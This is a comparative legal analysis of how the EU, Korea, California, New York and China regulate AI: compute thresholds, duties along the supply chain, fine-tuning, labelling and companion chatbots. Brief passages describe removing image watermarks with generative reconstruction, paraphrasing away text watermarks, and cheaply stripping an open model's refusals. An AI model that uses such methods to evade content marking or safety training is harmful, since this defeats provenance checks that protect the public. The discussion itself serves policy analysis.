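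For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the calculation is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the 10²⁶ that Korea and California use. The example is realistic, since Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta put its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵. A developer would have to train a 400-billion-parameter model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

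A second estimate, based on hardware records, is the number of chips times the operations each one performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. If 16,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the example model takes about 65 days to train. If the two estimates are far apart, an official has good reason to ask questions.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below every threshold here. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give about 6 × 10²⁵ and lead to the wrong conclusion that the EU's presumption applied.

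Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error, an underestimate of training compute. In this later stage of training, the model produces many answers and learns from their scores, but the formula omits the compute used to produce the answers. California's definition expressly includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so a developer near the compute threshold should rely on its hardware records.

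### What happens at each threshold

| Regime | Training compute | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ | The provider can contest the presumption; the Commission can designate models below the line |
| Korea | At least 10²⁶ | State-of-the-art technology, and likely widespread and significant impact |
| California and New York | More than 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties |

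EU law presumes that a model trained with more compute than a set threshold has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as its test performance and number of users.

Korea applies Article 32 only to models that meet all three of its conditions. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists them as at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute, cutting-edge technology, and a likely widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. Park and Eichen add life and physical safety to the last condition. Because all three are required, the second and third conditions can only narrow the set of models covered. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations stays outside Article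 32 however dangerous it is, and a model above the compute threshold can drop out once its technology is no longer state of the art.

California treats every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model, but it requires a safety framework only from developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York uses the same revenue figure. The revenue test spares universities and small companies, though few of them could afford to train such a model, since 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip and $2 per chip-hour. The test matters more for a well-funded start-up with few customers. Revenue is a fair guide to what a company can spend on compliance but a poor guide to what its model can do, so such a start-up could train a very capable model and still owe only the lighter duties.

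Far more models exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ than Korea's of 10²⁶. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind published models, had counted more than 30 above the EU's threshold by June 2025. Park cites Epoch's March 2026 estimates of 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Park found no Korean model above 10²⁶, so Article 32 has so far mainly concerned American developers. Some later flagship models probably exceed Korea's threshold too, but developers seldom publish their compute figures.

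### Objections to the compute test

A threshold for training compute doesn't count the compute a model uses when it runs. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example needs roughly 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it produces. If it produces 100,000 tokens on a hard problem instead of 1,000, it uses a hundred times more compute and may solve problems it would otherwise fail, but its legal status stays the same.

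Developers also get more capability from each operation every year. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using about one-eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10²⁵. Epoch also estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an older and weaker model. A fixed compute threshold can therefore exclude a capable new model while still covering a weaker, older one that took more compute to train.

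The usual reply is that a compute threshold is easy to check. A developer can calculate the total from its own plans before training starts and know which duties to prepare for. Tests of dangerous capabilities take much more work, require a model to test, and can miss abilities that the testers failed to draw out. A compute total is also harder to dispute than whether a model has a "significant impact".

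This is a good reply on behalf of developers, but officials have a harder time because they depend on the developer's figures. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported the Korean government's position that no model in the world yet met the 10²⁶ standard. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 were already out, and Epoch estimated that both were several times above it. Outsiders can do little to settle such a disagreement without the developer's records.

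Compute works best as a first filter, combined with a power to add models that it misses. EU law includes that power. Korea's Act does not, but a bill of 3 August 2026 would let the government designate models that pose a serious danger to national security or public safety, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The thresholds will also need regular changes. The Commission can amend the EU threshold by delegated act, and Korea's is set by decree, but California's is in the statute, so only the legislature can change it.

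### Uses that the lists miss

Lists of uses go out of date differently, when companies use AI for something the drafters did not mention. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar in November 2026 that Korea's list of high-impact uses leaves it unclear whether insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel decisions after hiring are covered (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang asked for a list that lets companies predict whether a use is covered, not for all of these uses to be classed as high-impact. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that could hurt consumers but may fall outside the high-impact class.

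이근우 reads the current wording more broadly. The Act mentions hiring and loans only as examples of judgements about individuals, so promotion and insurance underwriting could fall in the same field. Another bill that 안 describes would expressly add AI that significantly influences job placement, work allocation and personnel management, so its sponsors evidently did not want to depend on that reading. Annex III of the EU's Act already names promotion, some kinds of task allocation, and life and health insurance pricing.

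Drafters sometimes choose to leave systems out of the stricter category. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre relayed the criticism that Korea's draft rules generally left out surveillance technology that does not directly threaten life or physical safety. This is hard to reconcile with a statute that protects fundamental rights as well as physical safety, because surveillance can invade people's privacy without physically harming them.

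Korea can fill gaps in its list more easily than the EU can. The Commission may add uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas, while the Korean government can add a new field by presidential decree. The government could add the allocation of work this way without waiting for the National Assembly to pass the bill.

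## Deciding which company owes the duty

After classifying a system, a company has to work out which duties are its own. The frontier laws in California and New York place their duties on the company that trained the model. China's Interim Measures bind whoever offers the generative service to the public, even if another company trained the model. Japan's guidelines address developers, providers and business users separately, and the EU also gives each company in the supply chain its own duties. Korea's Act has only one category, the AI business operator, so the science ministry had to use its guidelines to divide the duties among companies.

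### The hiring example in Europe

Park's hiring example has a developer (A), a reseller (B), an employer (C) and a job applicant (D). If A's software rejects applicants without human review, it falls into the stricter category in both Europe and Korea.

Under the EU Act, A, the provider, has most of the duties. It must test and document the system before sale and design it so that a person can supervise it. C, the deployer, must assign competent staff to supervise the system and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. B, the distributor, must check that the product has its CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU law. B must also keep products that break the rules off the market, report problems and cooperate with officials. D has no duties and is the person the rules protect.

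This division gives each duty to the company with the control to carry it out. Only A can correct a fault in the scoring, and only C can make sure a manager looks at the rejected applications.

If company A builds its software on someone else's general-purpose model, the model's developer keeps the duties for the model and A has those for the system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. But if the developer has expressly excluded the EU market and A sells there anyway, the Commission treats A as the provider of the model too. A small firm should therefore read the model's licence before it builds anything for European customers.

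### The same example in Korea

The ministry's reading of C as a user rests on one word in the Act. An AI-using operator "provides" products or services using a developer's AI, and C provides jobs, not AI. Park sets out the result:

| | EU AI Act | Korean guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A, the developer | Provider, with most of the duties | Both AI developer and AI-using operator, with all the duties |
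| B, the reseller | Distributor, with light duties | AI-using operator, with most of the duties |
| C, the employer | Deployer, with duties during use | User, protected |
| D, the applicant | Affected person, protected | Affected person, mostly unprotected |

A and B owe their notices and protection plans to users, which here means C, the employer. They must tell C that the hiring software runs on AI, which C presumably already knows, but no one has to tell D.

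The Act protects affected persons directly only through its provision on impact assessments, which examine a system's effect on people's fundamental rights. An operator need only "endeavor" to carry one out, and the ministry cannot fine an operator that doesn't or order it to do so. D still has some rights under other statutes, such as the right to ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision under the Personal Information Protection Act.

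The ministry chose this reading because it feared burdening every industry. Companies that use AI far outnumber those that sell it, and most have no specialist staff to write risk plans. There is also an economic case for putting duties on the developer. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that the developer of a general-purpose model can usually add a safeguard more cheaply than a thousand companies further down the chain. Similarly, if the hiring software marks women down, A can fix the fault once for all its customers. But A cannot fix what C decides for itself, such as the score below which C rejects applicants, or whether to use the software for jobs that A never tested it on.

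The ministry's guideline on operators' duties partly addresses D's position. It separates users whom the AI affects directly ("Area A") from users whom it does not ("Area B"). A passenger in a self-driving taxi would belong in Area A and an employer in Area B. For Area B, the operator should design its user-protection plan with affected persons in mind. The guideline also calls on operators to try to assess how well the system protects those persons' rights, and recommends gathering their opinions every three or six months.

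Park finds no basis in the statute for these requests. An operator that ignores them probably breaks no law if a court reads "user" literally, but a court that looks to the Act's purpose might disagree. A cautious developer will comply anyway. It can usually reach applicants only through the employer, so the sales contract should require the employer to cooperate.

### Duties in the wrong hands

Park mainly objects that the ministry moved duties to companies that cannot perform them. Under the guideline, developers should monitor a system in real time, collect feedback, inspect it regularly and train people to oversee it. But once A has sold the software, C runs it, and A may never meet the people C rejects. In the EU, A would have to make oversight possible and C would have to carry it out.

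How badly this affects A depends on how A delivers the product. If the software runs on A's own servers, A can watch for errors and switch the system off, so it is fair to require A to do technical monitoring. If C runs the software on its own machines, A may see nothing. Either way, A cannot tell whether C's manager reads the applications or just clicks through them. The objection is therefore much stronger for human oversight than for technical monitoring.

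Park is also concerned about resellers. In Park's table of the guideline, an AI-using operator has 19 of the 23 compliance items, including monitoring and human oversight. These items apply to the reseller, B, even though it changed nothing in the software and is often a start-up, while the customer they protect, C, may be a large company with plenty of bargaining power. B is also the company expected to attempt the impact assessment. Since B does not deal with applicants, Park says it would have to imagine how customers might use the product and assess those uses.

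CCIA (2025), an industry group that represents technology companies, also asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers more clearly from those of companies that build AI into services for others. It wanted "user" to mean the person who ultimately receives the service, not a company that integrates AI into its own services.

Park would move only some of the duties to C. Deployers would become responsible for impact assessments, perhaps only public bodies at first, and Park would drop most duties that arise during use, leaving protection to the laws of each sector. D would then depend largely on employment law, where rejected applicants already have difficulty proving their case.

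C's exemption currently depends on the guideline. Park argues that both the words "by use of" and the Act's European model suggest the term "AI-using operator" was meant for deployers. An employer that relies on the exemption should at least know what it would have to do if a court agreed with Park.

### The lender that "provides" no AI

The word "provides" causes more trouble when a company builds AI for itself. In an example from Kang Ji-won, the Bae, Kim & Lee lawyer, reported by 김, a lender screens loan applications with its own AI. Because its customers receive loans, the lender could argue that it provides no AI to anyone and is therefore neither a developer nor an AI-using operator. It might then not have to tell applicants about the AI, and applicants who don't know about it are unlikely to contest the decision.

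Kang said that the law should rule this argument out, but did not say that it is right. The ministry's guideline gives it some support. By Park's account, the guideline excludes companies that use AI internally to develop products or services for their own business. It also excludes those that supply only what the AI produced, which would presumably cover a design studio selling pictures it made with an image generator. Shin & Kim, however, give a company that develops its own generative AI and provides loan screening as an example of both kinds of operator. They also list an exception to the notice duty for AI used solely for internal business purposes, so even a lender that counts as an operator might claim it owes no notice.

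If the lender's argument succeeds, its applicants are worse off than D. Employer C owes nothing, but A and B still have to manage the risks of the software they sold to C. A lender that builds its own software has no supplier, so nobody would owe any of the duties for high-impact AI. A bank could then escape the Act by replacing a supplier's tested product with software its own staff wrote.

The EU closes this gap by treating a company that develops a system for its own use as the provider, so the lender would be both provider and deployer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* similarly treats internal use of a general-purpose model as placing it on the market if that use affects the rights of people in the EU or is essential to a service for others. Korea could adopt the same test without making every office that uses a chatbot an AI business operator.

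### Changing someone else's system

In Europe, a company can take on a provider's duties without intending to. Hacker and Holweg list six ways this can happen. One is putting its own name on a high-risk system, so B may lose the lighter duties of a distributor as soon as it adds its logo. Another is changing a system's purpose. In their reading, a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few candidates immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check the results by hand. An employee could trigger these duties without the legal department knowing.

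A company also becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This is a change that the original conformity assessment did not cover and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. Suppose C retrains A's software on ten years of its own hiring decisions. If A had not planned for this, C probably becomes the provider, because those decisions may contain biases that A never tested for. A is then no longer the provider of that version, though it must usually still give C the information C needs.

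Companies have little official help in deciding which of them owes the duty. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

Korea has no such rule for high-impact AI. Park finds nothing in the Act or the guidelines about who takes over the duties when someone substantially changes a system or its purpose. After the same retraining, C might still be a protected user, and A might still be responsible for software that no longer works as it did when A tested it. The national AI strategy council has told the ministry to settle the matter.

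### Fine-tuning and the one-third test

The EU has a different test for general-purpose models, which companies often adapt by fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller, specialised set of data. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats any later training by the model's own provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

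Very little fine-tuning comes close. Take the model from the compute example, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, and fine-tune it on 1 billion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

(2.4 × 10²¹) ÷ (3.6 × 10²⁵) ≈ 0.007%

At the chip speed and price used earlier, that costs about $3,300. To reach one-third, the company would need 5 trillion tokens and about $17 million.

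A company that modifies a model often cannot find out how much compute the original took to train. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the threshold for its own changes is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its changes and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission within two weeks.

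Hacker and Holweg, discussing the Commission's consultation draft, object that compute is a poor measure of danger here because even a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They describe a company that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If the company is not a provider, nobody has to assess the resulting chatbot, because the original developer didn't make the change and a chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

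One proposal would keep the one-third compute test but add a "consequence scan", a short structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier that found a major new risk would become a provider, however little compute it had used. This would catch the hate-speech chatbot, but it would also give companies a reason not to look hard, since finding a risk would add to their duties. An official might do better to rely on the Commission's underlying test. The one-third figure is only an indicator of whether that test is met, so a modification that greatly increases systemic risk could meet it without reaching that figure. The Commission's FAQ makes this harder to argue, because it describes the figure as the specific point at which a modifier becomes a provider.

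### Korea's cumulative rule

For the largest systems, the Korean ministry proposes to count the total compute instead of the modifier's share. Under its draft notice on Article 32, an operator whose "substantial modification" brings an AI within the article's scope would take on every duty in that article. The total includes all training-related computation, including fine-tuning and data preparation, except computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities. The Business Software Alliance complains that the draft defines neither phrase.

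Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and another company adds 10²⁴, bringing the total to Korea's threshold of 10²⁶. If the model also meets the conditions on advanced technology and widespread impact, and the ministry considers the change substantial, the second company is responsible for the whole model, though it did only 1 percent of the training. The original developer has no duties under Article 32 because its model was below the threshold. Under the EU's test, the second company would have had to add about 33 times as much compute to become a provider.

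The Alliance argues that the duties fall on the company that knows least about the model. They cover the AI's whole life, but a company that fine-tunes a model doesn't receive the original training data, architecture or test results. The Alliance wants to limit that company's duties to the risks its own changes create. It also opposes making the original developer automatically responsible for what others do to the model later.

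The case for the ministry's rule is that, without it, one company could stop training just below 10²⁶ and a partner could finish, leaving a very capable model that no one had to assess. For the same reason, Hacker and Holweg defend a similar rule in the Commission's consultation draft, which counted the original and later compute together toward the 10²⁵ threshold.

The Alliance is right about the training records, but its solution would leave a gap in testing. The original training and later changes can combine to produce dangerous abilities, so somebody has to test the finished model. The modifier can do that without seeing the training data. It cannot explain decisions the original developer made months earlier, but the ministry could require that developer to supply the information. Hacker and Holweg propose a similar division, in which the developer tests the original model in general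 conditions and the modifier tests its version in the setting where people will use it. Keeping a copy of the original lets both companies check where a fault came from.

The draft may also miss larger modifications. As the Alliance describes it, a company that modifies an AI takes on duties when the change brings the AI into scope. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is already in scope, so a company could add as many again without taking on those duties. The ministry would have to argue that the company had become a developer in its own right.

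### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. The EU exempts providers of these open-weight models from appointing an EU representative and from preparing technical documentation for officials and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must release the model free of charge under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

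The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which is above the EU's compute threshold, would not qualify unless Meta showed that it was an exception. This is sensible, because a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Someone who spends a few thousand dollars removing a model's refusals falls far below the one-third threshold, so the assessment before release may be the only one anyone has to make.

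Korea's guidelines fit open-weight models badly. Under them, the developer of a high-impact system should give AI-using operators information and training, but a developer that posts its weights on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, usually doesn't know who those operators are. Park also finds it unclear whether general-purpose models are exempt from the high-impact rules. If they aren't exempt, a developer could owe duties for a hiring tool that a stranger built from its model. The strategy council has asked the ministry to exclude general-purpose models expressly and to adjust the duties for open-weight models where the company deploying them is identifiable.

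## Disclosing AI use, labelling output and protecting users

A company whose product generates text, images or sound usually has to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and to label or mark what the AI produces. These duties apply even if the product falls below every compute threshold and outside every list of sensitive uses. They therefore cover far more companies than the high-impact or frontier rules do, from two-person start-ups to OpenAI.

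### One image in Korea

Suppose a user in Seoul asks an image app for a picture of a collapsed bridge, views it in the app and then downloads it. Article 31 of the AI Basic Act imposes a duty at each stage.

The operator must tell users that a service runs on generative AI before they start using it. According to Shin & Kim, a line in the terms of use, a message on the screen or a sign at the place of sale is enough. Eichen adds that the operator can skip the notice where the use of AI is already obvious. Park is not sure that a general disclosure of this kind satisfies the statute, which requires the operator to "notify the user in advance". Showing a message on the screen costs almost nothing and avoids that doubt.

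The operator must indicate that generative AI made the picture when it appears. As long as the picture stays inside the app, a logo or sentence in the interface is enough, and the picture itself needs no mark. Under the ministry's guideline, a chatbot can show a notice when the conversation opens, a game can put the notice in a character's name, and a writing tool doesn't have to label every draft.

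When the user downloads the picture, the file must carry the label. The operator can either put a visible logo on the picture or use a machine-readable mark, which can be metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture) or an invisible watermark (a pattern hidden in the pixels). If the mark is machine-readable, the operator must also tell the user once, in text or sound, that AI made the picture. Park sees no good reason for this notice, since the user has just asked an AI for the picture and already knows.

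The operator doesn't have that choice for sounds, images and videos that are hard to tell from reality, which must carry a label people can perceive. A cartoon of the bridge could carry just the hidden mark and the one-time notice, but a photorealistic image of it would need a visible label. A realistic video must show its label from beginning to end. The rules are looser for artistic works, and a film could put the notice before or after the main content.

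Lawyers disagree on whether a company that only supplies the technology shares these duties. Eichen places them only on the AI-using operator, while Shin & Kim also places them on the developer in its example of software that makes film actors look younger. Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reports that the duties also cover foreign companies that serve users in Korea.

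The larger gap is that the Act does not stop a person who downloads the picture from cropping off the logo and posting the bridge as news, because that person is a user. Shin & Kim find no legal basis for penalising anyone except an AI business operator when a label disappears during distribution. Park objects that end users make most deepfakes, so the Act misses the people most responsible for them. China's labelling measures of September 2025 go further by requiring platforms to check uploads for marks, requiring users to declare AI-generated content, and banning anyone from maliciously removing a label.

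### The EU's marks and labels

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark the systems' output, and deployers to label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes marking, which puts a detectable signal in the content, from labelling, which gives people a visible notice.

| Stage | Korea | EU |
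|---|---|---|
| The picture appears in the app | Logo or notice in the interface | Machine-readable mark in the picture |
| The user downloads a cartoon version | Visible label, or hidden mark plus one notice | The same mark |
| The user downloads a realistic version | Visible label | The same mark |
| A newspaper publishes the realistic version | No duty if the newspaper is only a user | Visible label |

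A private person who posts the realistic picture as a joke has no obligations in the EU either, because the Act does not count personal, non-professional use as deployment. But EU rules cover some businesses that Korean rules do not. A film company that makes an actor look younger normally counts only as a user in Korea. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines of July 2026 treat the result as a deepfake that needs disclosure, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

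Article 50 also requires providers to make clear to people that they are interacting with AI, and the EU is stricter about how they do so. Faegre Drinker reports that, under the guidelines, a notice buried in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a vague name such as "assistant". A company that reuses its Korean notice in its European product could therefore break the rule. An AI agent, software that acts for someone, must disclose both that it is AI and whom it represents.

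Under the guidelines, a provider does not have to mark a translation or a grammar correction, but it must mark a summary or a substantial rewrite. It can also leave output unmarked in closed industrial or business-to-business settings if it has safeguards against misuse.

The labelling duty has applied to deployers since 2 August 2026. Systems already on sale had until 2 December to comply, but only with the machine-readable marking requirement. The maximum fine in the EU is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 30 million won (about $20,000) in Korea.

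The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, which tells an engineer very little. The code of practice of 10 June 2026 is much more specific. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) sets out its main demands on providers:

- two layers of marking in most cases, namely digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark
- a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words
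- a detection tool that is free in principle, though services with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use
- by 2 February 2027, a way to check a file without running every provider's detector in turn

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission. A company that doesn't sign must show each national authority that its own method is adequate. For now, it has little guidance besides the code. Officials were still writing the EU's common technical standards for marking on the day the December deadline passed, as 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reported.

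### How well marks survive editing

Anyone can crop a visible logo out of a picture. Moving logos on video are harder to crop, but 404 Media found websites that removed the one on videos from OpenAI's Sora 2 within days of the app's release in 2025.

Metadata can be lost accidentally when people copy, reformat or re-upload a file, as Mondaq notes, which is why the code also calls for a watermark. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its metadata intact to eight social platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*). Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it did so in the description.

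Invisible watermarks survive ordinary handling much better, but a determined person can remove them. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added noise to watermarked pictures and had a generative model reconstruct them. This removed one otherwise resilient watermark from 93 to 99 percent of pictures, while the simpler attacks they compared it with removed it from no more than 3 percent.

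Text is harder to mark because it has no pixels to hide a pattern in. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed one method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, a program uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then nudges the model towards green. Readers notice nothing, but a detector that knows the rule can count the green tokens. If the two groups are equal in size, about half the tokens in unmarked text will be green, and the detector measures how far a text departs from that:

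z = (green tokens − T/2) ÷ (√T/2), where T is the total number of tokens

Suppose the nudge makes 70 percent of tokens green. A text of 200 tokens would then have 140 green tokens and a z of 5.7. About one in a hundred million unmarked texts of that length would score that high. A text of 20 tokens would have 14 green tokens and a z of only 1.8, which about 6 percent of unmarked texts would reach. That rate is too high to support an accusation, so the code's exemption for short text makes sense.

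Paraphrasing, which another chatbot can do in a few seconds, has a similar effect. If only a quarter of the pattern survives in the 200-token text, the share of green tokens falls to 55 percent and the z-score to 1.4. About one in eleven unmarked texts would score at least that high.

Marks are useful for tracing content that nobody has tried to disguise, which is most AI-generated content. But the absence of a mark does not show that a person made a picture, since someone may have removed the mark or used a downloaded model with the watermarking code deleted.

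### The ban on intimate-image generators

Even a permanent label would do little for a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude picture of her, because the picture humiliates her even if they all know it is fake. The EU chose to ban this harm, and the ban, which also covers child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

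The ban on intimate material covers realistic depictions of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It excludes cartoonish pictures and edits that expose nothing more than the existing photograph, such as brightening it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so producing it by accident isn't a violation.

The hard cases are general image generators, whose providers need "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the preamble to the European Union's Omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The listed options include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abusive accounts. Providers must also plan for people who try to get round the safeguards, and must correct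 failures that users report.

Nobody has said how large a reduction is sufficient. If users make 100,000 attempts and the filters stop 99.9 percent, the system still produces 100 abusive images. An official could reasonably accept that figure from a provider that closes each loophole within hours and reject it from one that ignores complaints. Officials will probably decide most cases by comparing the system with the state of the art, because they can run the same requests through several competing products.

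Someone who tests whether an AI system can generate child abuse material might commit a crime by producing it. The preamble says that the ban should not prevent legitimate testing where national law provides a defence. A provider should check that its country's law provides one before its staff begin testing.

### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Users usually know that it is AI, but they may become dependent on it or turn to it in a crisis. After several deaths led to lawsuits, legislators added duties that go well beyond labelling.

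California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer-service bots and most video-game characters. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish that protocol. The protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service.

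California's law adds protections for users whom the operator knows to be minors. The operator must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The knowledge requirement weakens these protections considerably, because an operator that never asks users' ages may not know which of them are minors. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires the three-hour reminder for adults as well.

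China's Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Providers must make clear to users that they are talking to AI and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other services of this kind. If a user threatens suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

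That last duty makes errors much more harmful. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of such users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 135 of the 150 at risk and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, or about seven false alarms for each correct one. A false alarm in California shows someone a helpline number they didn't need, while one in China could lead to a call to a teenager's parents about a short story she was writing. Teenagers who expect such calls may stop confiding in anyone. The Chinese rule could still save someone who would ignore a helpline number, so it is worth keeping, but it needs a far more accurate detector.

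### Whether disclosure makes anyone safer

Korea's Act has separate articles on transparency and safety, and there is a good argument for keeping the two apart. A label does not change the content, so wrong medical advice is just as dangerous when it is labelled. A criminal who clones a voice to steal money will not disclose it. On this view, disclosure serves honesty and people's right to know whom they are dealing with, and a company should get no credit for safety just for labelling its output.

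The European Commission argues in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) that labels reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation". Deception causes ordinary harms, such as lost savings, and product-safety law has always counted warnings among a product's safety features. But labels can prevent these harms only if people act differently once they know that content is AI-generated.

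Experiments suggest that AI-generated content can influence people even when they have been told that AI generated it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw an authorship label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much opinions changed. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people fake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. The confession still influenced many viewers who had read and believed a warning.

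Labels can also reduce trust in accurate content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, found that labelling headlines "AI-generated" lowered belief in true ones as well as false ones. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling them "false". Doubting both kinds of headline is a sensible reaction, since "AI-generated" describes how someone made a headline and not whether it is accurate.

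Reminders that a companion chatbot is not human may also fail to protect users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that many users confide in a chatbot because it is not a person, so they learn nothing new from the reminder, and it may deepen the distress of those who are already lonely. Their argument is a reason to test the wording and timing of reminders on users, which neither California nor New York requires.

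Disclosure is best seen as a weak safety measure. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an engineering safety guide, ranks information for users last, after safer design and protective devices, because it works only if people notice and heed it. Disclosure helps most when the recipient can easily take a precaution, such as calling a relative back on a known number. Machine-readable marks may protect people better than visible labels because platforms can act on them automatically, without relying on someone to notice a small logo.

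Widespread labelling may also make unlabelled fakes more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that putting warnings on some false headlines led people to judge the unmarked false ones as more accurate. If honest companies label nearly all their output, people may be more likely to believe a fake picture of a collapsed bridge after a forger removes its label.

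## Testing generated content against numerical pass marks

China regulates what a chatbot writes as well as how providers label it, and has gone further than the other regimes in defining "safe" numerically. In the main test for a public chatbot, at least 90 percent of its answers to a set of risky questions must be acceptable.

### How a service gets its filing number

The Interim Measures of 2023 require a safety assessment and a filing from any provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people, but they don't explain how to do the assessment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied the method in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). A provider may assess its own service or hire an outside agency. The provider records whether it meets each provision, attaches evidence and submits the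 report with its filing.

The current version is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so departing from it is not in itself illegal. But its stated purposes include supporting filing and testing, and a provider that ignores it will have to convince officials some other way. TC260-003 expressly allowed providers to use their own measures if they could prove that these were equally effective.

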